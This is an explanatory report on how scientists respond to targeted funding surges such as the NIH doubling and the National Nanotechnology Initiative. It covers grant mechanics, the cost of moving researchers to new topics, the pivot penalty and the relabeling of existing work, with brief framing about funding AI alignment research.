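# How scientific communities respond to surges of targeted research funding, and what this suggests for AI alignment funding

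## What a targeted funding surge is, and the cases compared here

A targeted funding surge is a rapid, deliberate rise in research money for one area of science, large relative to what the area had before. Governments tend to start one when they see a threat or an opportunity. The Soviet satellite Sputnik spurred a steep rise in US federal research spending between 1956 and 1962, and smaller surges followed for cancer, the Apollo Moon program and nanotechnology. *What if Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (Freeman and Van Reenen, 2009) lists these as precedents for its main case, the doubling of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) budget between 1998 and 2003. Besides increasing the amount of research, a surge leads scientists to move to the favored topic or describe their existing work in its terms, and leads universities to hire people and construct buildings that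 still have to be paid for when growth stops.

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems reliably do what the people responsible for them intend. The field is small enough that a single large program could amount to a surge, and its funders have to choose how fast to spend, and how long to promise money for, before they can see how researchers respond. Funders in biomedicine, genomics and nanotechnology made those choices long enough ago that many of the results are now known, which gives alignment funders reason to study them.

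### How research money reaches a laboratory

Congress sets most federal research spending one year at a time. It passes authorization acts, which create programs and state how much Congress is prepared to spend on them, and appropriations acts, which supply the money. In 2006 President George W. Bush proposed to double basic research spending over ten years at three agencies that support the physical sciences. Congress authorized increases but then, as Freeman and Van Reenen note, did not appropriate the funds.

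The fiscal year (FY) begins on October 1, so FY2026 ran from October 2025 to September 2026. If Congress has not passed appropriations by that date, it either temporarily extends the previous funding arrangements through a continuing resolution or lets the government shut down. FY2026 began with a shutdown that lasted through November 11. By the end of November, the NIH had committed only about 5% of the grant money it had committed by the same point in the two previous years, according to *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026), a report by the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC).

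Agencies turn appropriations into grants. The NIH supplied about 56% of universities' federal research money in FY2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *NIH Grants Policy Under the Second Trump Administration* (2026). More than 80% of the agency's $47.5 billion budget goes out as grants, according to WXXI News' *Under Trump, NIH funding disruptions have evolved. Here's what the numbers show* (2026). The National Science Foundation (NSF) is the main federal source for basic research outside medicine, and the Departments of Energy and Defense pay for much of the rest. Procedures differ by agency; for example, DARPA, the Defense Department's agency for high-risk research, gives individual program managers far more discretion than the NIH does.

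The NIH usually funds research through project grants. The principal investigator, the scientist who holds the grant and runs the laboratory it pays for, proposes several years of work. A committee, mostly of scientists from outside government, rates the proposal on its merit. The advisory council of one of the NIH's institutes then weighs merit against other considerations, such as agency priorities, and the institute's director decides. Until November 2025, about half of the institutes relied mainly on a payline, a cut-off in the reviewers' scores. The NIH has since told them to consider the scores alongside its priorities and budgets. Awards also face a newer check after peer review. Jennifer Troyer, who directed grant operations at the NIH's genome institute until the end of 2025, told reporters that awards she had signed came back stopped, with a flag from the health department, the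 White House budget office or the White House itself, WXXI News reported. The NIH doubling and the Human Genome Project both came before these changes.

Most NIH applications are investigator-initiated, meaning that the scientist chooses the topic. In a targeted call, the funder reserves money for a stated topic and invites applications for it. The NIH's version is the request for applications (RFA). Under the NIH's *2.3.5 Types of Notices of Funding Opportunities (NOFOs)*, an RFA must give the scientific area, the estimated sum, the expected number of awards and the closing date, and the institute that issues it usually convenes a special review group. Applicants therefore compete with one another for the reserved money, whereas an investigator-initiated proposal on the same subject competes with everything else in its review round. The NIH can also publish a program announcement, which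 expresses interest in a topic but often reserves no money for it. The agency is now moving away from targeted calls. In *NIH’s Path to a Simpler Funding Opportunity Landscape*, Lorsch (2026), the official in charge of the NIH's outside grants, promised fewer of them and more room for scientists to propose their own topics, with no reduction in the number of applications funded.

Research grants usually last longer than the appropriations that fund them. Before 2025 the NIH typically approved a project for four or five years but paid for twelve months at a time, renewing the award each year without a new competition if the work was progressing. It had no legal obligation to renew, but it renewed most grants to the end of their term. Terminations were rare until 2025. By April 10, 2026 the health department had ended 1,392 NIH grants early, though many grants that it had cut off or paused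 later resumed. Paying year by year creates a commitment base, the part of a funder's yearly budget that it has already promised to grants from earlier years. In a 2004 glossary, the NIH put the commitment base at typically 70 to 80 percent of the money for research project grants.

A hypothetical example shows why this matters in a surge. Suppose an agency has $100 million a year and makes only four-year grants that cost $1 million a year each. In a steady state it supports 100 grants, of which 75 are continuing and 25 are new. If its budget then doubles in a single year, the continuing grants still cost $75 million, which leaves $125 million for new awards, five times the usual number. The next year the budget stays at $200 million, but 175 grants are now continuing, so there is room for only 25 new ones, the same as before the surge. The number stays at 25 for two more years, until the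 big cohort expires. During those three years the agency spends twice what it used to, but a newcomer's chances are no better than before, and they are worse if the surge has drawn in more applicants. In practice, budgets rise over several years and grants vary in length, which reduces the swing but doesn't remove it. Michael Lauer, who oversaw the NIH's outside grants from 2015 to 2025, used a similar hypothetical agency to explain to puzzled investigators why their odds do not follow the budget. NIAID's *Consider a Conceptual Approach to the NIH Budget and Success Rates* briefly describes his example.

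The official measure of those odds is the success rate, the share of reviewed grant applications that receive funding in a fiscal year. The NIH counts repeat submissions of a project in the same year as one application. In FY2025 it reviewed 62,592 applications for research project grants and made 8,161 awards, a success rate of 13.0%, down from 21.3% two years earlier, according to NIH's *Fiscal Year 2025 By the Numbers* (2026).

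More money does not by itself raise the success rate. *Understanding and Modeling NIH Research Grant Success Rates* (Berg, 2026) compared the NIH's appropriation with its success rate since 1990 and found a correlation of −0.69. When Berg corrected the appropriation for inflation and divided it by the number of applications, the correlation became +0.89. Part of that is close to arithmetic, since the number of applications is also the denominator of the success rate. Still, the comparison shows that a debate about budgets alone leaves out how many people the money attracts.

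Success rates from 2025 onward need careful interpretation because the NIH has started to pay for more grants in full at the outset. This leaves less money for new awards now but reduces the agency's commitments in later years. In the invented agency, $25 million of uncommitted money starts 25 grants if they are paid yearly and six if they are paid in full. AAMC estimates that the share of newly competed project grants paid in full up front rose from 10% in FY2024 to 25% in FY2025. The Congressional Research Service says the change is a likely reason for the fall in awards, and that a 13% rise in applications may also have lowered the success rate. Congress has since capped the practice at its FY2025 level.

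The history of the short project grant is relevant to surges because a private funder adopted the format to limit its commitments. Before the Second World War, the Rockefeller Foundation was the main nonprofit supporter of American biomedical science, and at first it gave large sums to whole institutions. When the Depression shrank its investments, it turned to small grants lasting a few years, which put less money at risk. Alan Gregg, who headed its medical division, complained that the foundation would become “a dispensary of chicken feed.” Lauer says in *What’s Wrong with NIH Grants?*, a Statecraft interview published after he left the NIH, that the agency took over the format after the war mainly because universities were used to it.

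A research grant covers a project's direct costs and also indirect costs, or overhead, which go toward the university's buildings and administration. Overhead accounted for $9.3 billion, or 28%, of the $33 billion that the NIH awarded in FY2024. In February 2025 the agency tried to cap the overhead rate at 15%, but a court blocked the cap, and an appeals court upheld that decision in January 2026.

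Grants also pay salaries. Money for salaries and running costs is called soft when it comes from grants that can end, and hard when it comes from an institution's permanent budget. A university on soft money may hire a scientist with funds for only the first few years. After that, the scientist has to win grants to cover much of their own pay and that of their staff, and if the grants stop, the laboratory closes. Lauer argues in the Statecraft interview that this arrangement pushes universities to expand. A grant covers the professor's salary and the stipends of graduate students and postdocs (scientists in temporary posts after the PhD), and it adds overhead on top, so a university gains by taking on people it could not support itself. Lauer now campaigns for reform and puts the point strongly, and overhead also covers real costs. But the mechanism requires no bad faith. Under soft money,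 a university can expand fast when grants are plentiful and face the costs later.

### Whole agencies, shared labels and single programs

Surges differ in what the money is for. Some raise a whole agency's budget, as happened at the NIH from 1998. The new money then spreads over thousands of topics, and a biomedical scientist can win some of it without changing topic.

In other cases the government puts one label on work in many agencies. The National Nanotechnology Initiative, which began in FY2001, coordinates such work. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative*, 27 agencies participated in 2013, and 16 of them had research money. Each agency keeps its own budget and rules, and the initiative's total is the sum of the spending that agencies classify as nanotechnology. The National Quantum Initiative, for research on computers, sensors and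 networks that exploit quantum physics, has a similar structure.

A government can also create a single project or program with its own goals and managers. Examples include the Human Genome Project, which set out to read the full sequence of human DNA, and each DARPA program. The BRAIN Initiative, which builds tools for recording and mapping brain activity, mostly fits this description too. Several agencies joined it, but its largest dedicated funds are at the NIH.

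| Case | Dates | Approximate sum | Form | End date set in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH budget doubling | FY1998–2003 | Yearly budget from about $13.6 billion to about $27 billion | Whole agency | The doubling had a five-year schedule; nothing fixed what came after |
| National Nanotechnology Initiative | From FY2001 | $20.9 billion over FY2001–2015, with a peak of $1.9 billion in FY2010 | Label across agencies | No |
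| National Quantum Initiative | From December 2018 | About $1.3 billion authorized for FY2019–2023 | Label across agencies | Only for the authorizations |
| Human Genome Project | 1990–2003 | About $3 billion | Single project | Yes: a fifteen-year plan, to 2005 |
| BRAIN Initiative | From FY2014 | About $1.5 billion in supplements for FY2017–2026, plus yearly base funding | Single program | Yes for the supplement, no for the base |
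| DARPA programs | From 1958, each usually three to five years | Often tens of millions of dollars per program | Single programs | Yes |

The sums in the table measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the cases. The NIH figures are yearly budgets before and after the surge, while the nanotechnology figure is a total over fifteen years. The quantum figure is the amount Congress authorized in the National Quantum Initiative Act of 2018, and agencies may have spent more or less than that. The genome figure is what the project's planners projected at the start. Some of the nanotechnology total may not be new money, since agencies were already funding some of this research before the label existed.

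End dates need the same caution. The 2003 law behind the nanotechnology program authorized money only through FY2008, but spending peaked two years later because Congress kept appropriating money without a new authorization. Unlike base funding, which comes up for renewal in the yearly budget, a supplement adds money for a fixed period and then ends. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 specified the amount of the BRAIN Initiative's supplement for each year through FY2026, after which it ends unless Congress acts again. A funding cliff is a large drop in money on a date known in advance.

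### What tends to follow the money

The responses come in a rough order, although they overlap and no single case shows all of them equally clearly. Scientists first apply for grants. Freeman and Van Reenen describe this as movement along a supply curve, in which researchers submit more proposals when an agency offers more and larger grants. Applications can rise again as funding falls and awards become scarce, because scientists who expect to be turned down send out several applications in the hope of winning one.

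Some applicants are new to the topic. Moving to it has a switching cost, which is the time, skill and output a scientist loses by changing subject. An easier option is relabeling, which means describing existing research in the program's vocabulary without materially changing the work. Funders may find it hard to tell relabeling from a real change of subject, because both produce proposals that use the program's vocabulary.

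Laboratories that win grants hire people, and universities construct buildings for the laboratories they expect to have. These commitments last longer than the grants behind them. A doctoral student may need five or six years, and a building has to justify its cost over decades. Money can also concentrate in laboratories and universities that are already well funded, since they have the staff and preliminary results to apply quickly. Agencies and scientists make promises about cures, products or dates, partly to start the surge and partly to keep it going.

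A budget that stops growing will cause a contraction even without a cut, once much of it is committed to grants from the growth years and the people hired on those grants apply for their own. Freeman and Van Reenen attribute these adjustment problems to any one-time surge that ends in a slowdown, and they would prefer spending to rise smoothly toward a chosen share of national income.

Field survival means that a research community still has its own people, posts and output after the targeted money ends. Posts are the hardest of these to keep. Papers and trained people can persist for some years, but if the program paid every salary, the community needs another funder, or a university willing to pay salaries from its regular budget, as soon as the program closes.

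## How much money it takes to move a scientist to a new topic

A targeted call can attract many applications without changing what many people work on, because the scientists who apply may already study its subject or a similar one. To build up a field, a funder also has to attract scientists from more distant topics, who have more to lose by switching.

### The applicant's choice

A scientist who reads a call can ignore it, apply with work already under way, or propose something new to fit it. The expected value of applying is the size of the award multiplied by the chance of winning, so a $2 million award with a one-in-five chance is worth $400,000. The money isn't ordinary income, though it pays part of the salary of scientists whose salaries depend on grants. The scientist must weigh this value against the time it takes to write the application and, for anyone who changes direction, the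 switching cost. That cost includes equipment, and a single piece of biomedical laboratory equipment routinely costs more than $100,000, as the economist Kyle Myers notes in *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), the main attempt to put a price on such moves. It also includes less visible factors, such as specialized knowledge that loses its use and the scientist's own preferences about what to study.

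Suppose, using invented numbers, that a targeted call and the ordinary competition both offer $2 million awards and that applications to each cost the same to write. A scientist with a 15% chance of winning the ordinary competition expects $300,000 from it. If the call covers the scientist's own subject and its reserved money raises the chance to 20%, applying to the call is worth $400,000, and the scientist will submit a project they would have proposed anyway. A scientist from a neighboring field has a thinner record on the topic, which might lower the chance to 10%, and preparing to change direction might cost $100,000. The call is then worth only $100,000 to that scientist, and the award would have to double to $4 million to match the ordinary competition. Scientists further from the topic therefore need larger awards, because they are less likely to win and must spend more to apply.

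The NIH reduces the risk a little. Scientists can't resubmit a failed proposal to the same targeted call, but they can revise it and submit it to the open competition.

### The price of a small change of direction

Myers estimated how much money it takes to move scientists to a new topic by studying the choices they made when the NIH issued targeted calls. Each call set aside roughly $2 million to $3 million for a fairly narrow topic, such as therapy for opioid abuse or brain tumors in children. His data ran from 2002 to 2009, according to *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?* (Dinerstein, 2019), a summary of the working paper. Solicitations of all kinds produced a growing share of new NIH research project grants, from 12.1% in 1998 to 22.0% in 2007, according to NIH's *NEDB Special Topic Targeted Research* (2008).

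Myers measured how far each call was from a scientist's past work using the algorithm that finds related articles in PubMed, the US government's index of biomedical papers. It rates two texts as similar when both make heavy use of terms that are rare elsewhere, so sharing the name of an uncommon virus counts for more than sharing the word "disease". He compared the stated objectives of every call with the earlier papers of all the scientists who might have applied, about 140,000 people, which gave him 20.2 million pairs of one scientist and one call. The scientist applied in about one pair in 1,800.

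He then modeled the decision to apply as depending on how closely the call matched the scientist's work, how much money it offered and how many rivals the scientist expected. Nobody records how many rivals applicants expect, and the number who actually applied is a poor substitute, because a call that is attractive for reasons missing from the data will draw both the scientist and the rivals. Myers therefore first estimated each scientist's probability of applying from the closeness of the match and the features of the call. He then added up everyone else's probabilities to get the number of rivals a scientist could reasonably expect, and estimated the decision again with that number included. The method assumes that one scientist's closeness to a call affects other people's decisions only by making that scientist more likely to apply.

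A scientist's closeness to the topic mattered far more than money. When a call was one standard deviation closer to a scientist's past work, the probability of applying rose by about 17.5 in 10,000, against an average of 5.5 in 10,000. Offering one standard deviation more money raised it by about 4 in 10,000. When Myers scored the match in other ways, closeness still had three to six times the effect of money per standard deviation. Most of the response came from the scientists closest to the topic. *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that being in the top percentile of similarity had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

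A larger purse also attracts more competitors, which makes it less appealing to each scientist. The estimated effect of a larger purse was about two-fifths smaller when the calculation did not account for expected competition. A funder who adds money to a call should therefore expect a weaker response than a scientist's interest in the money alone would suggest. Dinerstein reports that, in the working paper, scientists treated one additional competitor as equivalent to losing about $80,000 of funding.

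From these trade-offs, Myers calculated that a scientist would need about four times as much expected grant funding to accept a project one standard deviation further from their past work. That distance is small. His appendix gives the example of a team that had tested Zika vaccines in rhesus monkeys. A dengue vaccine trial in the same species would be an unusually close next project, and an average one would be a DNA vaccine against simian immunodeficiency virus, again in rhesus monkeys. The team would need the fourfold increase to be as willing to do the average project as the dengue trial.

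The abstract of the paper's 2018 version, reposted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), also gave the amount in dollars, an extra $1 million a year. The published abstract drops both this figure and the fourfold estimate and says only that a small change requires a substantial amount of money. The fourfold estimate is still in the published paper's appendix, so its absence from the abstract doesn't mean Myers abandoned it. In an essay for a London School of Economics blog, Myers put the amount at roughly $4 million for a 30% change in a scientist's work. This looks like the same estimate expressed as a total, since an extra $1 million a year over a typical four-year grant comes to $4 million. The NIH awards he studied averaged far less, about $1.9 million over their whole length, including overhead.

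Winners of targeted calls received first-year awards only about 9% larger than those of open-competition winners in the same research area and year. Among the few hundred scientists who had won more than once, the gap was about 22%. Both gaps are far smaller than a fourfold increase, which suggests that the calls mostly drew people who did not have to move far from their existing topics.

How well the estimate applies to a surge depends partly on how the NIH chose its topics. Myers learned from agency staff that they used calls to fill "portfolio gaps", areas where the NIH had no active grants. If scientists had been avoiding those areas for reasons unrelated to distance, such as poor prospects for results, the estimate overstates how much money it takes to get them to move a given distance. Requests from Congress bias the estimate in the opposite direction, because members tend to ask for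 research on diseases with active lobbies and promising science. The NIH then often broadens the request. When Congress asked for work on Zika after the 2016–17 outbreak, the agency included a Zika vaccine in a wider call for countermeasures against select pathogens, which more scientists could answer without going far from what they knew.

The other difference is how long the funding lasts. Myers treated each call as a single event, which is reasonable because NIH calls seldom recur. If scientists expect a surge to last ten years, those who change topic can spread the switching cost over several grants, so the money needed per grant should be less than his figure. If they expect the funding to stop after one round, his figure is the better guide, though it may be too low for people who would have to switch back.

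### What the premium buys

A high price would be acceptable if the scientists who respond do more with the money, and Myers found signs that they do. At the NIH, a review group rates proposals for several disease institutes together, but each institute funds its own. One of two equally good proposals can therefore be funded while the other is not, because its institute has less money left. Myers compared such proposals to separate the effect of a grant from the quality of its winner, using about 29,500 open applications and 4,900 applications to targeted calls.

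Winners of targeted grants published more than unsuccessful applicants, and their papers moved closer to the objectives of the call. Both effects faded after four to five years. Myers infers that a lasting change of focus may take much larger sums. The shift in topic could also reflect relabeling, with winners describing the same research in the call's vocabulary while the grant ran.

Targeted and open grants had similar effects on the quality of the journals in which winners published. When he compared applicants competing for the same pot of money, winning either kind of grant raised the average impact factor of a scientist's journals by about 5% to 7%. Looser comparisons favored the targeted grants, but the difference could easily have been chance. He thinks targeted calls have an advantage because of who applies to them. Before the funding decision, applicants to targeted calls and to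 open competitions both averaged about 17 papers as first or last author, but afterwards the targeted group averaged 10.3 and the open group 9.0.

In 2018 Myers judged the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research to be "quite similar", but in the published abstract he wrote that more productive applicants may more than offset the additional cost of directed research. Because his conclusion changed this much between drafts, the paper is weak evidence for preferring targeted money. It is better evidence against the worry that a funder who reserves money for a topic will get second-rate applicants.

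### The penalty for moving

Scientists' reluctance to change topics makes sense if their work suffers when they do. *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) measured this across science as a whole, using 37 million papers from 1970 to 2020, all by researchers with at least five publications, and 1.8 million US patents from 1980 to 2015.

Their measure of movement compares the journals cited in a new paper with those the same author cited in the previous three years. A score near 0 means the author is drawing on nearly the same mix of sources as before, and a score near 1 means almost no overlap. For example, three authors who published on COVID-19 in 2020 scored 0.18, 0.51 and 0.95. The main measure of impact is whether a paper is a hit, meaning it is among the most cited 5% of papers in its field and year.

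The further researchers moved from their earlier work, the lower their chance of producing a hit. Hill and colleagues call this the pivot penalty. It remained when they compared new papers with an author's entire past output, and when they replaced the 40,225 journals with 154 broad fields. It also appeared among inventors with patents. With the broad fields, only 5% of papers scored above 0.5, so many of the moves in the main analysis stayed inside one discipline, and scientists can face the penalty without leaving their own.

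Scientists who change topic may differ from those who stay, and perhaps they move because their old work was going badly. Unplanned events help test whether this explains the penalty for moving. Hill and colleagues studied researchers whose fields were hit by retractions or failed replications, as well as the rush into COVID-19, for which they found about 95,500 papers from 2020 by searching titles and abstracts for the disease and its virus. The penalty for moving further from earlier work also appeared among researchers who turned to the pandemic, even though they had a sudden, common reason to move and journals and funders were eager for results.

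This seems at odds with Myers's finding that targeted grants do as well as open ones, probably partly because the winners of targeted grants have moved only a little. The measures also differ, because Myers looked at the standing of the journals and Hill and colleagues at citations to the individual paper. A newcomer's paper may attract few citations because the work is weaker, or because people in the new field don't yet know the author. The difference matters to a funder because a newcomer who stays can solve the second problem in a few years.

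*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) finds that the penalty also affects people at the start of their careers, before they have built up expertise or a reputation to lose. Applicants to doctoral programs were at a disadvantage if they came from another discipline. Those who enrolled were less likely to graduate than students who had stayed in their field, and no more likely to write papers of exceptional impact. A recommendation from someone who published in the new discipline appeared to remove about three-quarters of the disadvantage at admission, but the evidence is only suggestive. If this holds, a shortage of established scientists in a new field would also limit how many recruits could get such a recommendation.

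### New scientists or borrowed ones

Every scientist who moves into a favored topic leaves another one, at least until universities can train more people. The pandemic was an extreme test because researchers had only months to respond, and training new ones takes years. Riccaboni and Verginer (2021), in *The Impact of the COVID-19 Pandemic on Scientific Research in the Life Sciences*, scored subjects by how closely they were related to COVID-19 and compared them before and after the outbreak. Publications, grants and clinical trials shifted abruptly toward the related subjects, and papers on those subjects became much more likely to appear in high-impact journals. The shift also changed the focus of many other fields.

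A topic can therefore bring attention to the scientists who enter it, even though the pivot penalty still applies among them. If two virologists turn to COVID-19, both gain from the demand for such papers, but the one who already worked on coronaviruses gains more. Scientists thus have a strong incentive to enter a fashionable topic even if they will do worse there than colleagues whose earlier work was closer to it. Other subjects lose the time these scientists would have spent on them, whether or not the new work turns out well.

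Ordinary targeted calls draw less effort away from other research. The winners in Myers's study published more in total as well as moving toward the call's topic, so the money paid for some additional work and didn't only redirect effort. But the calls he studied were small relative to the field around them, and a $3 million program can find a few willing laboratories without depleting any other subject. A surge that is large relative to the number of qualified people also has to fund scientists for whom the topic is a poorer match.

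## Relabeling existing research: the National Nanotechnology Initiative

A scientist who finds it too difficult to change topic can still win targeted money if the program's definition already covers their work. The definition used by the US National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI) made this easy. It covers research that aims to understand and control matter at scales of about 1 to 100 nanometers, where materials can behave in unusual ways that allow new uses. A nanometer is a billionth of a meter, about the length of ten hydrogen atoms in a row.

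Chemists, biologists and materials scientists had worked at the nanometer scale for decades. Schummer and Baird (2004), in *Nanotech Challenges, Part I*, recalled that some fifteen years earlier, people would have thought of making new materials at that scale as synthetic chemistry or materials science. Murtaugh (2003), a biologist who kept a blog, described what sounded like a medical "nanoparticle" and then revealed that it was Herceptin, a cancer drug made of antibodies. An antibody easily meets the size test, since it is roughly ten nanometers across. The requirement of unusual behavior could in principle exclude things that are merely small, but the people who judge whether a behavior is unusual often have a reason to decide that it is.

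### From one abstract to a national total

A hypothetical chemist has spent ten years making platinum particles about five nanometers wide to clean car exhaust. Her early abstracts mention "finely dispersed platinum". Once the government starts funding nanotechnology, she writes "platinum nanoparticles" and adds a sentence about controlling matter at the nanoscale. The new description is accurate. She keeps the same furnace and microscope, and the rewording takes her only an afternoon. If it raises her chance of a $2 million award by one percentage point, it is worth an expected $20,000 to her.

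Her university can do something similar. Suppose it has a catalysis center, a group of surface physicists and a shared microscope room, and a funder invites proposals for nanotechnology centers. The university can put all three under one director and call the result a center for nanoscale science. At first, only the name and the organization chart change. The center becomes more than a new name if it later hires people or buys instruments that the old groups would not have had. The chemist Derek Lowe, quoted by Murtaugh, warned readers not to imagine that universities were founding departments of nanotechnology. He thought it was arriving in many existing fields at once.

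The agency that funds the chemist then has to report how much it spends on nanotechnology. Its staff can count the platinum project and similar existing grants along with grants from new targeted calls. If the existing grants come to $80 million and the new ones to $20 million, the agency can report a $100 million program, although only a fifth of it is new money. Staff who identify relevant grants by reading abstracts will also find more once scientists have changed their wording. Relabeling is hard to police because nobody has to say anything false.

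### How agencies add up the budget

President Clinton launched the initiative in 2000, in his budget request for FY2001, after federal agencies had funded nanoscale research for over a decade with little coordination. Six agencies initially took part: NSF, NASA, the NIH, the Departments of Defense and Energy, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology. According to the Congressional Research Service, regular appropriations grew every year until FY2010, when they reached about four times their starting level. Its report *Nanotechnology* shows that they had fallen by 25% by FY2016, while federal research spending overall fell by less than 1%.

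Spending later rose past the old peak. The table's figures from FY2024 onward come from the *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* (2026), by the National Science and Technology Council, the White House body that coordinates science policy across agencies.

| Fiscal year | NNI total | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $1.913 billion | Regular appropriations, the peak of the first decade |
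| 2016 | $1.435 billion | Regular appropriations |
| 2024 | $2.248 billion | Actual spending |
| 2025 | $2.122 billion | Estimate from enacted budgets |
| 2026 | $1.449 billion | President's request |

The FY2024 total was 17.5% above the FY2010 peak, but prices rose considerably more over that period, so it bought less. The FY2026 figure is the president's May 2025 request, which Congress need not follow. The request would cut the total by almost a third and NSF's part by two-thirds. The supplement to each year's budget usually reports actual spending from two years earlier.

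Officials call this kind of total, based on the agencies' own classifications, a crosscut. Each agency sets its figure in coordination with the White House and Congress. The 2003 law that gave the initiative a legal basis authorized money for only five agencies, which did not include the NIH or the Defense Department. The coordinating committee kept counting those two agencies' spending, which made up just over half of the total in FY2024.

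Agencies decide which of their work counts as nanotechnology, so the reported total can change even when the research doesn't. For FY2024, NASA included nanotechnology work in its science directorate that it had not reported in earlier years. Between 2020 and 2022, the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority, which pays for vaccines and drugs against public health emergencies, put almost $5 billion of supplemental money into work that counts as nanotechnology. Much of this was probably for COVID-19 vaccines that carry genetic material inside nanometer-sized fatty particles. The council leaves that money out of its graph of the initiative's funding, which would otherwise show 2020 as by far the largest year.

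Even a single agency's figure for a single year can vary. In its FY2026 budget request, NSF put its planned nanotechnology spending for FY2024 at $362.6 million. The National Science and Technology Council lists the actual amount as $453.0 million, 25% more. The gap could come from plans changing during the year or from different ways of counting, and the totals alone aren't enough to tell which.

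These figures are therefore a poor measure of how much new research the initiative paid for. Growth after the first year is also ambiguous, particularly at the NIH, whose whole budget was doubling until 2003. If the NIH's nanotechnology spending had simply kept pace with the rest of its budget, the initiative's total would have risen even though the agency was spending no larger a share on nanotechnology. To measure how much research was new, an agency would need to apply one fixed definition of nanotechnology to its grants from before and after 2000.

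The same work can also count toward more than one initiative. NSF reports separate crosscuts for nanotechnology, quantum information science, and microelectronics, and a grant for a nanoscale quantum device fits at least two of them. The council now presents nanotechnology as a foundation for artificial intelligence and quantum technology, the current administration's priorities. It also features the 2025 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, awarded for work on porous crystals called metal organic frameworks. Chemists first made these in the late 1980s, more than a decade before the initiative existed, although one of the winners later received money from several of its agencies.

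### Drexler's complaint

Critics soon accused scientists of renaming old work. In June 2003 the journalist Noah Shachtman covered the dispute for Wired News and summarized it in a post, *"Nano" a Gigantic Label* (2003). He wrote that nanotechnology was supposed to mean manipulating individual atoms and molecules to build ultrasmall machines, but that scientists were doing chemistry, biology and materials science on a small scale. The chemist Mark Ratner told him that scientists were using the name "nano" to dress up their research.

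The older meaning came mostly from the engineer Eric Drexler. In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, he imagined molecule-sized machines, called assemblers, that would build objects from atoms. Some accounts credit him with inventing the word nanotechnology, but according to World Wide Words, he popularized it. The word had earlier referred to very precise machining of surfaces.

Drexler had a personal interest in the dispute because the program largely excluded his proposal, molecular manufacturing. He stood to gain if people came to believe that mainstream scientists had taken over his term and the money attached to it. Ratner's criticism is harder to discount as self-interested, since he had written a popular introduction to nanotechnology and benefited from the enthusiasm for it.

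Drexler's own position was also milder than the accusation. In Nanobot's *Intel's 'Nano Inside'* (2003), a blogger reported asking him whether Intel's new chips, with features 65 nanometers wide, were nanotechnology. Drexler thought they qualified, and said he had never objected to the new use of the word and only wanted people to understand that it was new.

The best evidence that scientists reframed existing work comes from Granqvist and Laurila (2011), *Rage against Self-replicating Machines*, which examines how people in the United States described nanotechnology between 1986 and 2005. It draws on 16 interviews, 52 newsletters from the futurist Foresight Institute, 262 news items from the journal *Science*, 12 congressional hearings and several hundred press stories. Futurists around Drexler initially led the discussion of nanotechnology. As the idea spread through popular culture, scientists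 saw that it was politically useful. After the initiative began, they applied the name to several existing lines of research and marginalized the futurists. Because the study concerns how people talked about the field, it can show that reframing happened but not how much of the funded research was otherwise unchanged.

Reframing also doesn't prove that Drexler's program lost money it would otherwise have received. Many scientists doubted that assemblers could work. The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued with Drexler about this in *Chemical and Engineering News* on December 1, 2003, two days before the president signed the nanotechnology act. Granqvist and Laurila treat the exchange as a sign that scientists had rejected the futurist meaning of nanotechnology. If reviewers found assemblers implausible, they would have turned down proposals to develop them, whatever chemists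 called their own work.

### Separating new words from new work

To detect relabeling, a researcher can compare what the same scientists wrote before and after the money arrived. Scientists who have only relabeled their work will use new words in titles and abstracts but cite the same literature and use the same materials and instruments. Those who have changed their research will also cite different work and use different methods. Methods are probably the most reliable sign, since anyone can add a few fashionable references, but learning a new technique takes time and money.

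The comparison also needs similar scientists who did not get the money, because fashionable terms spread among unfunded scientists too. Suppose 10% of funded scientists' abstracts used nano terms before the program and 70% did afterwards, while among similar unfunded scientists the share rose from 10% to 50%. If the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way, the funding accounts for 20 points of the funded group's 60-point increase. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. If the share of references to unfamiliar journals rose from 20% to 25% in both groups, the money changed the funded scientists' vocabulary but had no visible effect on their sources.

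It is difficult to find suitable unfunded scientists to compare with funded ones. Unsuccessful applicants may have adopted the same words while writing their proposals, which would make the effect of funding on vocabulary look too small. Winners may also have been closer to the topic from the start. A study could partly avoid these problems by comparing equally good proposals, only some of which were funded, as Myers did, and scoring the applicants' later papers with Hill and colleagues' measure of movement. If it also tracked wording, it could separate relabeling from real movement fairly well.

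The studies of nanotechnology publications are cruder because they follow a body of papers rather than individual scientists. *Measuring the development of a common scientific lexicon in nanotechnology* (Arora, Youtie and colleagues, 2014) examined 21 years of nanotechnology papers. In the early 1990s fewer than 10% contained a term beginning with "nano", and by 2010 nearly 80% did. The early papers must have been included because of other features, so the vocabulary spread across a subject that researchers were already studying. The data start about a decade before the initiative, so scientists may have adopted some of the words before there was a program to reward them.

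Over the same period, the share of papers directed at biomedical and clinical uses rose from just over 5% to more than 11%. This looks like a change in content, but biologists could produce the same pattern by relabeling their existing work, as Murtaugh jokingly did with Herceptin. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate words that scientists adopted in response to policy from words that the science required, but they think the shared vocabulary has intellectual foundations.

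How a researcher defines the field affects any test for relabeling. A search for "nano" misses relevant papers and catches irrelevant ones, such as those that mention NaNO2 (sodium nitrite). In *Updating a Search Strategy to Track Emerging Nanotechnologies*, Wang, Porter and colleagues (2019) added searches for particular materials, such as graphene, and for certain microscopy techniques when they appear alongside words such as "film" or "quantum". They also included specialized journals. Their search found about 2.3 million records from 1991 to 2017, of which about 1.5 million matched "nano". The remaining third can help researchers look for relabeling because it contains work that belongs to the field by subject but not by name. If a scientist's earlier papers are in that third and their later papers match "nano" but use the same materials and instruments, the scientist has probably changed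 only the wording.

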